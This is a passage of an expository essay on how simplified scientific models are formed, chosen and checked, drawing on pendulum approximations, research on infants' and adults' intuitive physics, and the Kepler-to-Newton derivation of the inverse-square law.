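# How reasoners form abstractions, decide which simplified model applies, and check it

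## What is an abstraction, and what does it mean for one to hold?

A model is a simplified stand-in that people use to reason about some part of the world. Philosophers of science call that part of the world the target system. The model may be a set of equations, a diagram, a computer program or a small wooden car in a wind tunnel. Researchers in several fields, including the history and philosophy of science, cognitive psychology, statistics and, more recently, machine learning, study how people arrive at models, choose one for a given problem and find out where it fails.

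Strictly speaking, an abstraction is a description of a system that keeps some of its features and drops the rest. People also commonly use the word more loosely for any simplified model.

A reasoner with limited time and memory has to leave things out. Suppose a person wants to predict when a weight swinging on a string will swing back. Each litre of air around the weight holds roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and recording the position and velocity of each molecule takes six numbers. A machine that wrote down a billion numbers a second would need almost five million years to record one litre. Even with a complete and accurate list, the person would still have to find the few entries that matter and calculate with them before the weight swung back. The list would also describe only one weight at one instant, whereas a rule based on just the length of the string and the strength of gravity applies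 to playground swings and pendulum clocks as well.

### Omission and distortion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* distinguishes two ways of simplifying. In Aristotelian idealization, the modeller ignores every property that seems irrelevant to the problem. In Galilean idealization, the modeller deliberately distorts things, as when physicists put point masses on frictionless planes or economists assume that buyers know everything. Many models do both. A mechanical model of the solar system ignores nearly everything about the planets except what affects their motion, and it treats each planet as a perfect sphere.

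"Idealization" on its own usually means Galilean idealization, a deliberate falsehood that keeps a model tractable, but usage varies a good deal. Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) found little sign in thirty years of literature that philosophers were converging on a common account.

An example from Frigg's *Models and Theories* (2023) shows the difference between abstraction and idealization. A teacher wants to calculate how fast the children on a schoolyard swing move and where they are at each moment. She ignores that the seat is painted blue, that the frame is pine and that a neighbourhood association donated the swing. These omissions are abstractions in the strict sense. She also idealizes the swing by assuming that the ropes are rigid and weightless, that a child's mass sits at a single point and that neither the air nor the axle resists the motion.

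Ignoring friction looks like an omission, just as ignoring the paint does, but Frigg counts only the first as a falsehood because the model represents forces and friction is a force. A model with gravity alone therefore gets the total force on the child wrong. It doesn't represent colours at all, so ignoring the blue gets nothing wrong. Nancy Cartwright, for one, disagrees with this distinction. She lets abstractions neglect factors that make a causal difference, and so lets them be false.

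Frigg's distinction implies that someone can distort a target system while thinking that they have only simplified it, and that studying the model alone will not reveal the mistake. Until the late 1990s, for example, global climate models left out vegetation. Plants affect the amount of carbon in the atmosphere, which affects temperature, and the models did represent temperature. The modellers chose to leave the plants out, but whether that choice made the models false depended on the earth and not on what the modellers believed.

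Some distortions are easy to undo. The teacher could add a term for air resistance and solve a harder equation. Philosophers call this kind of idealization "controlled". Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue that other distortions can't be removed without dismantling the whole model.

### Norton's distinction

*Approximation and Idealization* (Norton, 2012) distinguishes two terms that people often use interchangeably. An approximation is an inexact description of the target system, while an idealization is a second system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties give an inexact description of the target.

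His example is a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a weakly resisting medium. With g for the acceleration due to gravity and k for a friction coefficient, its speed after a time t is

v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

Early in the fall, the first term, gt, is nearly equal to the full solution. Someone who writes v = gt to mean that this body falls at about that speed has made an approximation, and gt is too large by a fraction of roughly kt/2. Someone who instead imagines a second body falling in a vacuum, for which v = gt is exactly right, has made an idealization.

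Both people get the same numbers, but the distinction matters because the imaginary body has other properties that someone might wrongly attribute to the real one. For example, the body's speed grows without limit in the vacuum but levels off at g/k in the resisting medium. Norton also points out that one can always discard the imaginary system and keep its formula as an approximation. The opposite step sometimes fails because there is no suitable system for which the formula would be true, as happens with certain infinite limits.

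Frigg uses "approximation" more narrowly, for a mathematical expression that is close enough to another to replace it. An approximation in this sense need not describe anything in the world. The difference is small in practice, and the pendulum example contains both an idealization and an approximation on either account.

### The pendulum

Imagine a point mass on a weightless rigid rod of length L, with no friction and no air. This is the idealization. If θ is the angle between the rod and the vertical, Newton's second law gives

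d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ

The equation has no solution in elementary functions. For small angles, measured in radians, sin θ is very nearly θ, and putting θ in its place is the approximation. The solutions of the new equation are ordinary sine and cosine waves, which repeat after a period of

T = 2π√(L/g)

The formula does not include the amplitude, which is the largest angle the pendulum reaches from the vertical, so a wide swing should take exactly as long as a narrow one, as Galileo believed.

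He was wrong about wide swings. Since θ is always larger than sin θ, the simplified equation has too strong a pull towards the centre and its pendulum comes back too soon. Conservation of energy leads to the exact period, which one can write as a series in x = sin(θ₀/2), where θ₀ is the amplitude:

T_exact / T = 1 + x²/4 + 9x⁴/64 + …

The table's period ratios for 30 degrees and above come from Gatland (2007), *Systematic approximations for the period of a finite amplitude pendulum*. The ratio at 10 degrees comes from the series, and the last column comes from comparing θ with sin θ.

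| Amplitude | Exact period is longer than the formula's by | Formula falls short of the exact period by | Formula's pull at the top of the swing is too strong by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 30° | 1.7% | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 45° | 4.0% | 3.8% | 11% |
| 60° | 7.3% | 6.8% | 21% |
| 90° | 18.0% | 15.3% | 57% |

At 90 degrees, the formula underestimates the period by 15.3% of the exact value, or 18% of the formula's own value.

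Even the exact result is exact only for an idealized pendulum that nobody can build. In *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum* (2006), Lima and Arun tested the result on a real pendulum, a 0.4-kilogram lead cylinder on 1.5 metres of cotton thread, timed with a laser beam and a light sensor. They chose the lead, the shape and the thread length to keep the air's effect small, and their measurements stayed close to the exact curve up to 90 degrees. Older stopwatch measurements by other physicists departed from the curve above about 35 degrees, which Lima and Arun attribute to the air. So a discrepancy, the difference between what a model predicts and what someone observes, can come from the approximation (θ for sin θ) or from the idealization (no air), and a single reading is not enough to tell which.

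### Holding for a quantity, within a tolerance, over a range

Whether the formula holds at 30 degrees depends on the tolerance, which is the largest error that the model's user can accept for the purpose at hand. There is no universal figure for the tolerance. Norton remarks that an error of 10% may count as a good approximation in one context and a glaring mismatch in another.

A schoolchild who times one swing of a metre-long pendulum with a stopwatch will be off by around 0.2 seconds, the average human reaction time. The swing takes two seconds, so the timing error is 10%, and the formula's own error stays below that up to an amplitude of about 70 degrees. If the child reduces the timing error to 0.1%, which Lima and Arun give as typical for a stopwatch experiment, the limit drops to 7 degrees.

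A clockmaker needs even greater accuracy. If a clock's pendulum swings at 10 degrees and its rod is cut to the length the formula gives, the 0.2% error makes the clock lose more than two and a half minutes a day. Antique astronomical clocks swung at less than 1.5 degrees, where the loss is under four seconds a day.

The clockmaker can correct a constant loss by slightly shortening the rod, but the amplitude drifts as the mechanism's push on the pendulum varies. When the amplitude falls from 10 degrees to 9, the clock gains about half a minute a day, while a fall from 1.5 degrees to 0.5 gains it only about three seconds. The clockmaker therefore needs the formula to be right that the period doesn't change with the amplitude, even if the period it gives is slightly off. Around 1670 clockmakers made the simple formula good enough for their clocks by adopting a new driving mechanism that cut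 the pendulum's total arc from about 100 degrees to between 4 and 6.

So one has to name the quantity as well as the tolerance. Norton observes that a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block if the question is how it stacks, but perhaps not if the question is how it floats. Similarly, for a pendulum with an amplitude of 90 degrees, the formula's period is off by 15%, while the pull it assumes is off by 57% at the top of the swing. Predictions of where the weight will be at a given moment also get worse with time, because small errors in the period add up. *Finding the period of a simple pendulum*, a student's paper by Graber-Mitchell (2018), calculates this effect for an amplitude of 45 degrees. The period is only 3.8% off, but after about 13 swings the prediction is half a cycle out, which puts the predicted weight at the opposite end of its path from the actual one. Even at 10 degrees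 this takes only about 260 swings, or nine minutes for a metre-long pendulum. For predictions of position, then, the range has to include a length of time as well as an amplitude. If the question is how wide the swing will be in an hour, the frictionless model doesn't work at any angle, because its swing never shrinks.

The domain of validity of a model is the set of situations in which its error on a stated quantity stays within the tolerance. In symbols, for a quantity q and a relative tolerance ε, it contains every situation s for which

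|q_model(s) − q_true(s)| ≤ ε · |q_true(s)|

The same formula for the period has a domain of all amplitudes up to 7 degrees at a tolerance of 0.1%, and up to 16 degrees at 0.5%. Engineers who build computer simulations use a very similar definition. Sargent (2015) counts a model as valid for a set of experimental conditions if its accuracy is within the range its intended purpose requires, and notes that the same model may be invalid under other conditions. In an earlier paper, Sargent warns that success under many tested conditions does not guarantee success everywhere in the domain where people intend to apply the model. Philosophers have developed a related position called "adequacy for purpose".

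A prediction can also fall within the tolerance by luck. Suppose a child measures the string 3.5% too long and lets the pendulum swing at 30 degrees. The wrong length raises the predicted period by 1.7%, which happens to be how much the formula underestimates the period at that angle, so the prediction matches the stopwatch. At 10 degrees they no longer match. For this reason the philosopher Jeffry Ramsey, whose argument Frigg reports, holds that a good approximation must be more than close, and that the user must also be able to control the error, rule out that some other error is cancelling it, and justify the step. The small-angle formula can meet this standard because the series shows how large the neglected terms are before anyone takes a measurement.

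### Origin, choice and check

Where a model comes from, how someone chooses it for a case and how someone checks it are separate questions. The formula for a pendulum's period is correctly derived from Newton's laws and the small-angle approximation, but a person who applies it at an amplitude of 90 degrees will still be off by 15%. Checking the formula at 5 degrees would not have revealed that error.

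People often choose a simplified model before there is anything to measure. The teacher in Frigg's example replaces sin θ with θ because she judges that a child cannot take the swing very far from the vertical. She could not have derived that judgement, which is about children and swings. She puts the limit of the approximation at about 22 degrees, and if the swing stays within it, her calculated period will be less than 1% off. Someone has to watch the swing to check that it does, and time it with a stopwatch to find out whether the neglected air matters.

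How someone arrives at an abstraction is a separate question from whether it holds. According to a familiar story, Galileo got the idea that a pendulum's period is constant from watching a chandelier. The story, true or not, has no bearing on whether the formula holds at 30 degrees, but it does raise the question of how anyone comes to see a swinging lamp as a weight with a length and a period.

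## How does a person get from perception to ideas about how things move?

Long before they study physics, people divide what they see into objects and expect those objects to behave in certain ways. Psychologists call this ability intuitive physics. Someone who sees a lamp as a single solid object hanging from a chain has already greatly simplified the scene without deciding to.

### What infants expect

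Infants can't describe their expectations, so developmental psychologists infer them from how long infants look at things. An experimenter repeats an event until the infant gets bored and looks away sooner, then shows two new outcomes, one ordinary and one that an adult would call impossible. If infants look longer at the impossible one, and a control group shows no such preference for the same final scene, researchers conclude that the outcome went against the infants' expectations.

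Elizabeth Spelke and three colleagues used this method in a 1992 paper, *Origins of Knowledge*. Four-month-olds watched a ball fall behind a screen, which then rose to show the ball on the floor. Once the infants had lost interest, the experimenters put a shelf above the floor and dropped the ball again. When the screen rose, the ball was sometimes on the shelf and sometimes on the floor below, as if it had passed through the shelf. The infants looked longer at the ball on the floor, although they had already seen it there many times.

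From this and related experiments, Spelke's group concluded that young infants expect objects to move along unbroken paths and not to pass through each other. The group did not find the same early expectations about gravity or inertia, but *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability* reports that infants as young as three months implicitly understand that unsupported objects fall. By about six months, according to *Human's Intuitive Mental Models as a Source of Realistic Artificial Intelligence and Engineering*, infants expect rigid objects, soft objects and liquids to behave differently.

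If an infant looks longer at one outcome than another, that shows the infant can tell them apart, but not how. Infants' expectations are also coarse, enough to rule out a ball passing through a shelf but not to work out where a rolling ball will be in two seconds.

### A rough simulation

Adults make much finer predictions, such as whether a stack of dishes is about to topple. *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) proposed that people do this with an "intuitive physics engine", a mental process similar to the software that moves objects around in a video game. *Chain of Time* (2025) breaks such an engine into components. The first turns an image into a description of the scene, the second moves that description forward in time, and an optional third turns the result back into an image. The description is already an abstraction,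 because it contains little more than positions and shapes.

In the version that Battaglia and colleagues tested, the engine calculates the motion in short steps. It runs several times from slightly different starting points, because the person can't see exactly where everything is. The person's judgement is an average over the runs.

Suppose a cube ten centimetres wide sits on another of the same size, 4.5 centimetres off centre. It will stay there, because its centre of mass is half a centimetre inside the edge of the lower cube. But if a person's estimate of its position has a typical error (a standard deviation) of two centimetres, then in about 40% of the person's mental simulations the upper cube starts more than five centimetres off centre and falls. The person will therefore think a stable stack is quite risky.

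In the first experiment, 13 people looked at 60 towers of ten blocks and rated on a seven-point scale whether each would fall. Their average ratings correlated at 0.92 with the noisy simulation, but at only 0.64 with an exact simulation, which used the same physics with the blocks' true positions. People's answers agreed with the exact outcome just 66% of the time. One tower was so delicately balanced that it looked as if it would fall, but it stood. People rated it among the least stable, and it collapsed in almost all of the noisy simulations.

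The researchers reached 0.92 by choosing the amounts of noise that fitted best, which were a position error of 20% of a block's shorter side and a disturbance about as strong as a light tap. The evidence is stronger because the same settings also worked in a second experiment, in which people judged which way a tower would fall. The average judgement was within 45 degrees of the simulation's for 89% of the towers. Similar simulations also did well with blocks of different weights and with blocks on a table that someone bumps. Rules based on geometric features, such as the heights and positions of the blocks, consistently did worse.

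The 66% figure probably understates how well people judge everyday stacks, most of which are more clearly stable or unstable than these towers. Battaglia and colleagues estimated from the variation in people's answers that each judgement drew on only three to seven runs of the simulation.

### Beliefs about paths

Many people mispredict the path of a moving object, which is surprising if they carry around a rough version of Newtonian mechanics. In *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) asked university students to draw the paths of objects in several situations. In the best-known problem, a ball rolls out of a curved tube that lies flat. Nothing pushes the ball sideways after it leaves the tube, so it travels in a straight line. Over half of the students showed striking misconceptions, including many who had taken physics courses, and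 many believed that an object would follow a curved path with no force acting on it. Over a series of studies up to 1994, about 36% of the paths that people predicted were curved, and the figure was 49% for people with no formal education in physics.

McCloskey also asked students where a ball lands if someone drops it while walking. The ball keeps its forward speed, so it lands ahead of the point where it left the hand. About half of the students thought it would land directly below that point, according to results McCloskey described in *Scientific American* in 1983.

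His explanation was that people believe in something like impetus, the medieval idea that a push gives an object an internal force that keeps it moving and gradually fades. On this view, a ball in a curved tube picks up a curved impetus, while a ball that someone carries picks up none and so falls straight down when dropped.

The mistake doesn't seem to be simply left over from infancy. In *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986) gave the tube problem to college students and to children aged 4 to 12. Preschoolers and kindergartners did as well as the college students, and school-aged children did worse.

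The mistake also depends on how the experimenter poses the problem. People tend to answer correctly if the tube is a garden hose with water coming out. In *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*, accuracy rose when people had to catch a real ball as it came out of the tube. *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding* treats such errors as either a product of experimental demands or broadly consistent with dealing effectively with the world.

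These results make it hard to infer from a drawing how someone would act. But the stated belief can still mislead people, because they have to rely on stated beliefs when they reason about things they can't see or catch, which are common in physics.

### Judgements that a full simulation would not produce

The drawings don't rule out that people simulate motion well but describe it badly. Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2019) tested the simulation account more directly in *Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning*, using tasks similar to those that had supported it.

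In one experiment, 100 people saw an unstable tower of ten blocks and four pictures of collapsed towers, only one of which could have come from the original. In the others, blocks were missing, extra, or different in shape or colour. People got 6.33 out of 14 right on average, compared with the 3.5 expected from guessing. They did worst when one block had changed shape, getting 19% right, even though a simulation has to keep track of shape to work out how the blocks collide.

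It isn't clear how much we can learn about simulation from this. The original tower stayed on the screen, so participants could have solved some of the problems by counting blocks. Those who failed to do so may not have compared the pictures carefully.

In a second experiment, 60 people watched the first two seconds of clips in which two separate chains of events unfolded, such as two balls rolling down two series of ramps. They had to say which ball would reach the ground first. A simulation moves everything forward together, so it should get the order right when the paths are clear. People got 4.77 of 12 right on average, which is worse than a coin toss. The researchers had designed the clips to mislead, for example by making the eventual loser move faster at first, so the result shows that people's answers can differ from what a simulation would predict, but not that this is common.

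The third experiment is the hardest to explain away. People saw a pink sphere falling towards a hole in the grass while a cannonball flew towards the sphere, and the clip stopped before the two could collide. On average, they gave the sphere a 37.4% chance of ending up on the grass. When asked about the same scene at another point, they gave a 44.7% chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass. This is a conjunction fallacy, a judgement that two events together are more likely than one of them alone.

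Running full simulations and counting the outcomes cannot produce this pattern, because every run in which the cannonball hits the sphere and the sphere lands on the grass is also a run in which the sphere lands on the grass. Two small batches of runs might differ by chance, but not consistently in the same direction.

Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2020), in *Broken Physics*, tested whether people had misread the question. With 180 new participants and three different wordings, the gap was still about seven points. Another 100 people made the same error in three other kinds of scene, with average gaps from 3.7 to 10.1 points. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* found the effect in some new tasks but not in others. The group's 2021 journal paper, *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics*, argued that the core assumptions of simulation accounts appear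 incompatible with what is known about cognition in general.

### Simulating only part of the scene

Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, accepted the finding but not the conclusion. They proposed that people mentally simulate only the objects that seem relevant. People simulate the cannonball when a question asks about it, but sometimes don't when the question mentions only the sphere.

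Let s be the probability that a person simulates the cannonball when the question doesn't mention it, and h the chance that it hits the sphere. Let g₁ be the chance that the sphere lands on the grass after a hit, and g₀ the chance that it does so without one. The person's estimate for the grass is then

p(grass) = s · [h · g₁ + (1 − h) · g₀] + (1 − s) · g₀

while the estimate for a hit followed by the grass is h · g₁. Suppose that the sphere is right above the hole, with h = 0.8, g₁ = 0.6 and g₀ = 0.05. The chance of both events is 48%. Someone who always simulates the cannonball gives the grass alone 49%, which is consistent. With s = 0.87, the average estimate for the grass alone drops to 43%, and the fallacy appears.

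The value 0.87 best fitted the judgements of 60 people on 15 scenes. With that value, the model's predicted gaps correlated at 0.91 with the actual gaps. This reply makes predictions that could have failed, which matters because a defender can call almost any error an approximation. It implies that the fallacy should shrink or vanish when the sphere starts well away from the hole. Over all 15 scenes, people did rate the two events together as less likely than the grass alone, by 5.9 points, whereas in the scenes most like the original ones they rated the two together as more likely, by 9 points.

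The reply covers only part of the challenge. Bass and colleagues tested cannonball scenes but not the missing blocks or the reversed order of events, and in a few positions people committed the fallacy where the model predicted they would not. One scene in *Broken Physics* is especially difficult to explain this way. People thought it more likely that a tower would stay up and a certain block was heavy than that the tower would stay up. The block is part of the tower in both questions, so it's hard to see which object a person would be leaving out.

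Recent work has shifted from whether people simulate to what they include and when they simulate at all. In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026), a person's mental picture of a ball falling through a board of obstacles starts with only the ball and the goal. The person's gaze follows the simulated ball as it moves, and they add an obstacle only when the ball's path comes near it. This gives a concrete mechanism for how people choose what to simulate, which Bass's group had left open.

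People may simplify an object's shape too. Video games often draw an object in fine detail but calculate collisions with a much rougher shape, and according to *Towards aligned body representations in vision models* (2025), mental simulation probably relies on approximations as well. *Modeling The Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (2026) studies which shapes people use, partly through their judgements of when objects will collide.

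Other researchers think that people often don't simulate at all. Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2023), in *Integrating Heuristic and Simulation-Based Reasoning in Intuitive Physics*, argue that people use a simple rule, even a biased one, when the effort it saves is worth the expected loss of accuracy. *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) also combines simple rules with simulation, on the grounds that simulation alone doesn't fully explain people's judgements in some demanding or unfamiliar situations. This kind of mixture fits the evidence better than either account alone, but without a theory of when people switch between the two methods, it can accommodate nearly any result.

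### What teaching changes

Physics teachers have measured how well people replace their stated beliefs about motion with Newton's. Their standard test is the Force Concept Inventory, which David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published in 1992. It has multiple-choice questions in everyday language, with common misconceptions among the wrong answers. One question, similar to McCloskey's tube problem, asks what path a ball takes after it leaves a curved channel on a frictionless table.

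In 1998 Richard Hake compared scores from before and after 62 introductory mechanics courses with 6,542 students. Because the classes started at different levels, he divided each class's improvement by the most it could have improved:

gain = (average after − average before) / (100% − average before)

A class that goes from 40% to 55% has a gain of 15/60, or 0.25. The 14 traditional courses, which relied mainly on lectures, averaged a gain of 0.23. The 48 interactive courses, in which students worked through conceptual problems and got immediate feedback from classmates or instructors, averaged 0.48. Gains reached 0.3 in 41 of the interactive courses and in none of the traditional ones.

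Hake did not assign students to courses at random, and he relied on teachers to send him their results, so unusually good courses may be overrepresented. But selection alone cannot easily explain a difference this large and consistent. Even the interactive courses closed only about half of the gap to a perfect score. Having to predict what will happen, argue about it and find out evidently does more to displace a student's existing idea about motion than hearing the correct law, which does little.

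### What a formal law adds

Everyday experience does support the idea that motion fades by itself. A book that someone slides across a table soon stops. Newtonian mechanics agrees about the stopping but attributes it to friction, a force that acts on the book from outside. If the book starts at speed v on a level surface and μ is the coefficient of friction, it stops after a distance of

d = v² / (2μg)

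with g as in the pendulum formula. At two metres per second, the book slides about half a metre on a table with μ = 0.4 and about ten metres on ice with μ = 0.02. A belief in fading impetus gives no reason for the twentyfold difference. The formula does, because it has a separate variable for the surface, and someone can measure that variable in one experiment and use it to predict another.

Measurement also helps where perception is too imprecise. The upper cube in the earlier example was half a centimetre from falling, and an error of two centimetres made falling and staying up look almost equally likely. With a ruler that cuts the error to one millimetre, that half centimetre is five standard deviations, which removes the doubt. The person also has to know what to measure, which here is the distance from the cube's centre of mass to the edge of its support.

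Finally, the formula for the book has explicit conditions. The surface must be level, friction must not change with speed, and air resistance must be small. Someone who expects the book to stop "about there" may well be right, but has no list of conditions to check if the book goes further than expected.

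## How did astronomers get from observations to Newton's laws?

Isaac Newton published his laws of motion and gravity in 1687 in his book, the *Principia*. He drew on experiments with falling and rolling objects, and on about a century of measurements of where the planets appear in the sky. Astronomers could only watch the planets, whereas experimenters could slow a motion down or smooth its path. By 1680, astronomers had several ways of predicting the planets' positions that worked about equally well.

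### Galileo's inclined plane

Falling objects move too fast to time by eye. Galileo, in *The Two New Sciences*, began with a definition instead. He considered a body that gains equal amounts of speed in equal times, and showed that it covers the same distance as a body moving steadily at half the final speed. Since the final speed grows with the time t, the distance d grows with its square. In modern notation, with a for the acceleration,

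d = at²/2

Galileo wrote the book as a dialogue, and one of the characters accepts the mathematics but doubts that real falling bodies move this way.

Galileo answered with an experiment. He cut a straight groove into a board 12 cubits long (about six metres, if a cubit is half a metre), polished it, lined it with smooth parchment and rolled a bronze ball down it. He raised one end of the board by one or two cubits, for a slope of 5 to 10 degrees. To time the ball, he let a thin jet of water run into a glass as it rolled, then weighed the water.

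A fall of six metres takes 1.1 seconds, while a ball takes about 4.5 seconds to roll down the gentler of these slopes. Galileo reported that repeated timings never differed by more than a tenth of a pulse beat, or a little under 0.1 seconds, which is 2% of the roll time but 8% of the fall time. The ball covered the first quarter of the board in half the time it took to cover the whole board, and over a hundred trials, at every slope, the distance was proportional to the square of the time. The historian Alexandre Koyré doubted that Galileo had done all the experiments he described, but later researchers have repeated this one.

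The polish and the parchment reduced friction without removing it. A gentler slope would have made friction matter more, because the pull along the slope shrinks while the friction hardly changes. A rolling ball also gains speed more slowly than a sliding one because it has to start spinning too, but its acceleration is reduced by the same fraction all the way down, so the distance still grows with the square of the time. Someone who used the board to calculate the acceleration of free fall without accounting for the spin would get a figure nearly 30% too low.

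Galileo also reasoned about a slope that he couldn't test. A body's tendency to descend is greatest on a vertical path and weakens as the slope flattens, in proportion to the slope's height divided by its length. On a level surface the tendency is zero. A real ball on a level board still soon stops, though it rolls farther if the board is polished. On a perfectly smooth board, which no one can make, nothing would speed the ball up or slow it down, so a ball at rest should stay at rest and a moving one should keep moving. Galileo's level surface followed the curve of the earth, whereas in Newton's first law the body continues in a straight line.

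### From positions to orbits

Astronomers on a moving Earth see only a planet's direction, not its path. In the late sixteenth century the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the planets' positions against the stars to within a few minutes of arc, without a telescope. A minute of arc is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full Moon is about 30 minutes wide.

To turn these directions into an orbit, someone has to find a curve and a timetable that together reproduce them. Johannes Kepler, who had worked for Brahe, did this in the first two decades of the seventeenth century. He rejected a circular orbit for Mars because it missed some of Brahe's positions by eight minutes of arc, and eventually arrived at three rules:

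- Each planet moves in an ellipse, with the Sun at one of its two foci.
- The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times (the area rule).
- The square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its mean distance from the Sun (the 3/2 power rule).

By the area rule, a planet speeds up as it approaches the Sun. Mars moves about 21% faster at its nearest point than at its farthest. The elliptical shape of its orbit is much harder to detect, because the orbit is only 0.4% narrower than it is long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* states that, for every planet then known except Mars and Mercury, astronomers could not have told an ellipse from a circle with the Sun off centre.

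Astronomers adopted the ellipse mainly because Kepler had correctly predicted that Mercury would pass in front of the Sun in 1631. They were less convinced by his physical reasons for the area rule, and several replaced the rule with something else. Smeenk and Schliesser report in *Newton's Principia* that the French astronomer Ismaël Boulliau dismissed Kepler's physical account as "figments".

### Seven methods and one set of data

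In *Closing the Loop*, the philosopher George E. Smith lists seven methods Newton knew by about 1680 for calculating planetary orbits. All used an ellipse, but they differed in how they placed the planet on it at a given time and how they found the planet's mean distance from the Sun.

| Astronomer | Position on the ellipse | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler | Area rule | From observations |
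| Horrocks | Area rule | From the period, by the 3/2 power rule |
| Boulliau | A geometric construction | From observations |
| Streete | Boulliau's construction | From the period, by the 3/2 power rule |
| Wing, at first | Steady turning about a point that oscillates around the empty focus | From observations |
| Wing, later | His own geometric construction | From observations |
| Mercator | Another geometric construction | From observations |

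All seven were accurate to roughly five minutes of arc, though that figure is loose. Smith's (2014) lecture course *Philosophy 167* describes modern recalculations in which several tables from the period give positions for Mars that are off by more than ten minutes. Thomas Streete's tables were the most accurate overall, and Streete didn't use the area rule. An astronomer who trusted the best tables would therefore have chosen a rule for the planets' motion that Newton's theory later contradicted.

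A short calculation shows how such different rules can agree. Suppose that a planet turns at a steady rate as seen from the empty focus, the one without the Sun. Let e be the eccentricity, which measures how far the Sun is from the centre of the ellipse, and let M be an angle that grows steadily from 0 to 360 degrees over one orbit. Seen from the Sun, this planet differs in position from one that obeys the area rule by about

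(e²/4) sin 2M

For Mars, e is 0.093 and the difference is never more than about 7.5 minutes of arc. The maximum is two minutes for Jupiter and a quarter of a minute for the Earth. The difference reaches half a degree only for Mercury, which is hard to observe because it stays close to the Sun. An astronomer can reduce these differences further by letting the point of steady turning move, as Vincent Wing did at first.

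Philosophers call this situation underdetermination. The available evidence fits several incompatible theories, so it can't settle which is right. Stan, Smeenk and Schliesser use the term in *Theory, Evidence, Data* for the position of astronomers in the 1670s. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem thought that every physical law was underdetermined, because measurements have limited accuracy and some other law will always fit them just as well.

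### No planet moves in an ellipse

In 1684 the astronomer Edmond Halley asked Newton what path a body would follow if a force pulled it towards a centre and weakened with the square of the distance. Newton replied with a nine-page paper that connected this inverse-square force to the ellipse. It also showed that the area rule follows from any force that always points to one centre, however its strength varies.

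We can see why by treating the force as a series of brief tugs at equal intervals. Between tugs, the body moves in a straight line at constant speed. Without a tug, the triangles swept out in successive intervals would have equal bases along that line and the same height, so their areas would be equal. A tug towards the centre shifts the body's next position parallel to the line joining the body to the centre at the moment of the tug, which leaves the area of the next triangle unchanged. As the intervals shrink to zero, the tugs become a continuous force and the jagged path becomes a curve.

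The area rule now had a physical meaning that the rival constructions lacked, but Newton soon realized that real planets can't follow it exactly. They pull on each other and on the Sun, so the Sun moves too. In a paragraph he added to the paper, he concluded that the planets do not move exactly in ellipses or follow the same orbit twice. He thought calculating their true motions exactly was probably beyond the human mind.

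This made the underdetermination worse. Better observations might have eliminated some of the seven methods, but if the true paths are too complicated to describe, any simple rule is only an approximation, and other rules can match its accuracy. Smith reads the whole *Principia* as a response to this problem.

### Inferences that survive small errors

Newton knew that his premises about the planets were slightly false, so he needed inferences in which a small error in the premise causes only a small error in the conclusion. He proved, for example, that if a body very nearly obeys the area rule around some centre, the force on it points very nearly towards that centre. His Latin phrase for "very nearly", *quam proxime*, occurs 139 times in the *Principia*.

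The best example gives the strength of the force. Take an orbit that is nearly a circle, and suppose that the force varies as the distance to the power n, so that n = −2 for an inverse-square force. The planet's distance from the Sun swings in and out around its mean value, rather like a pendulum, and completes √(3 + n) swings per revolution. The angle θ that the planet travels between its farthest and nearest points is half a swing, so

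θ = 180° / √(3 + n), and therefore n = (180°/θ)² − 3

If θ is exactly 180 degrees, the farthest point stays in the same place from one revolution to the next, and n is exactly −2. If θ is slightly larger, the orbit slowly turns, which astronomers call precession.

The Moon's orbit around the Earth turns by about three degrees per revolution. Half of that belongs to the journey from the farthest point to the nearest, so θ is 181.5 degrees and

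n = (180/181.5)² − 3 = −2.0165

Newton wrote the excess over 2 as 4/243. A precession that any careful astronomer could see thus changes the exponent by less than 1%.

The planets' orbits turn much more slowly than the Moon's. Because this precession accumulates with each revolution, even rough observations can put a tight limit on its rate. Suppose a century of observations shows that Mars's orbit turned by no more than one degree. Mars goes around the Sun about 53 times in that time, so its orbit turns by less than 0.02 degrees per revolution, and n is within about 0.0001 of −2.

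Newton never inferred the inverse-square law from Kepler's ellipse, though modern textbooks often do. A force proportional to distance also produces an ellipse, but it points to the centre of the ellipse instead of a focus. These points are close together in a nearly circular orbit, so a small error about where the force points can change the inferred power of distance, n, from −2 to +1.

But precession tests each orbit separately, so Newton used Kepler's 3/2 power rule to show that a single force covers all the planets. For a planet in a circular orbit of radius r and period T, the acceleration towards the Sun is proportional to r/T². Under Kepler's rule, T² is proportional to r³, so the acceleration is proportional to 1/r². Here too, a small error in the power changes the result only slightly. If the power were 1.51 instead of 1.5, the force would vary as the distance to the power −2.02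 instead of −2.

Strictly, this shows only that the force was very nearly inverse-square during the century or so of observations. It also assumes that the force depends on distance and not on direction, which takes for granted that René Descartes was wrong to think that whirlpools of invisible matter carried the planets around. The Moon's extra 4/243 was another weakness, because Newton attributed it to the Sun's pull but used a value for that pull twice the one he gave later in the same book.

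### From an approximate law to an exact one

Newton then took the law of gravity to be exact unless new observations showed otherwise. He knew that this went beyond his evidence. On Smith's reading, it was justified because the law identifies conditions under which the rules Newton had started from would be exactly true. If the Sun were at rest and the other planets exerted no pull, a planet would obey the area rule exactly and move in an ellipse that never rotated.

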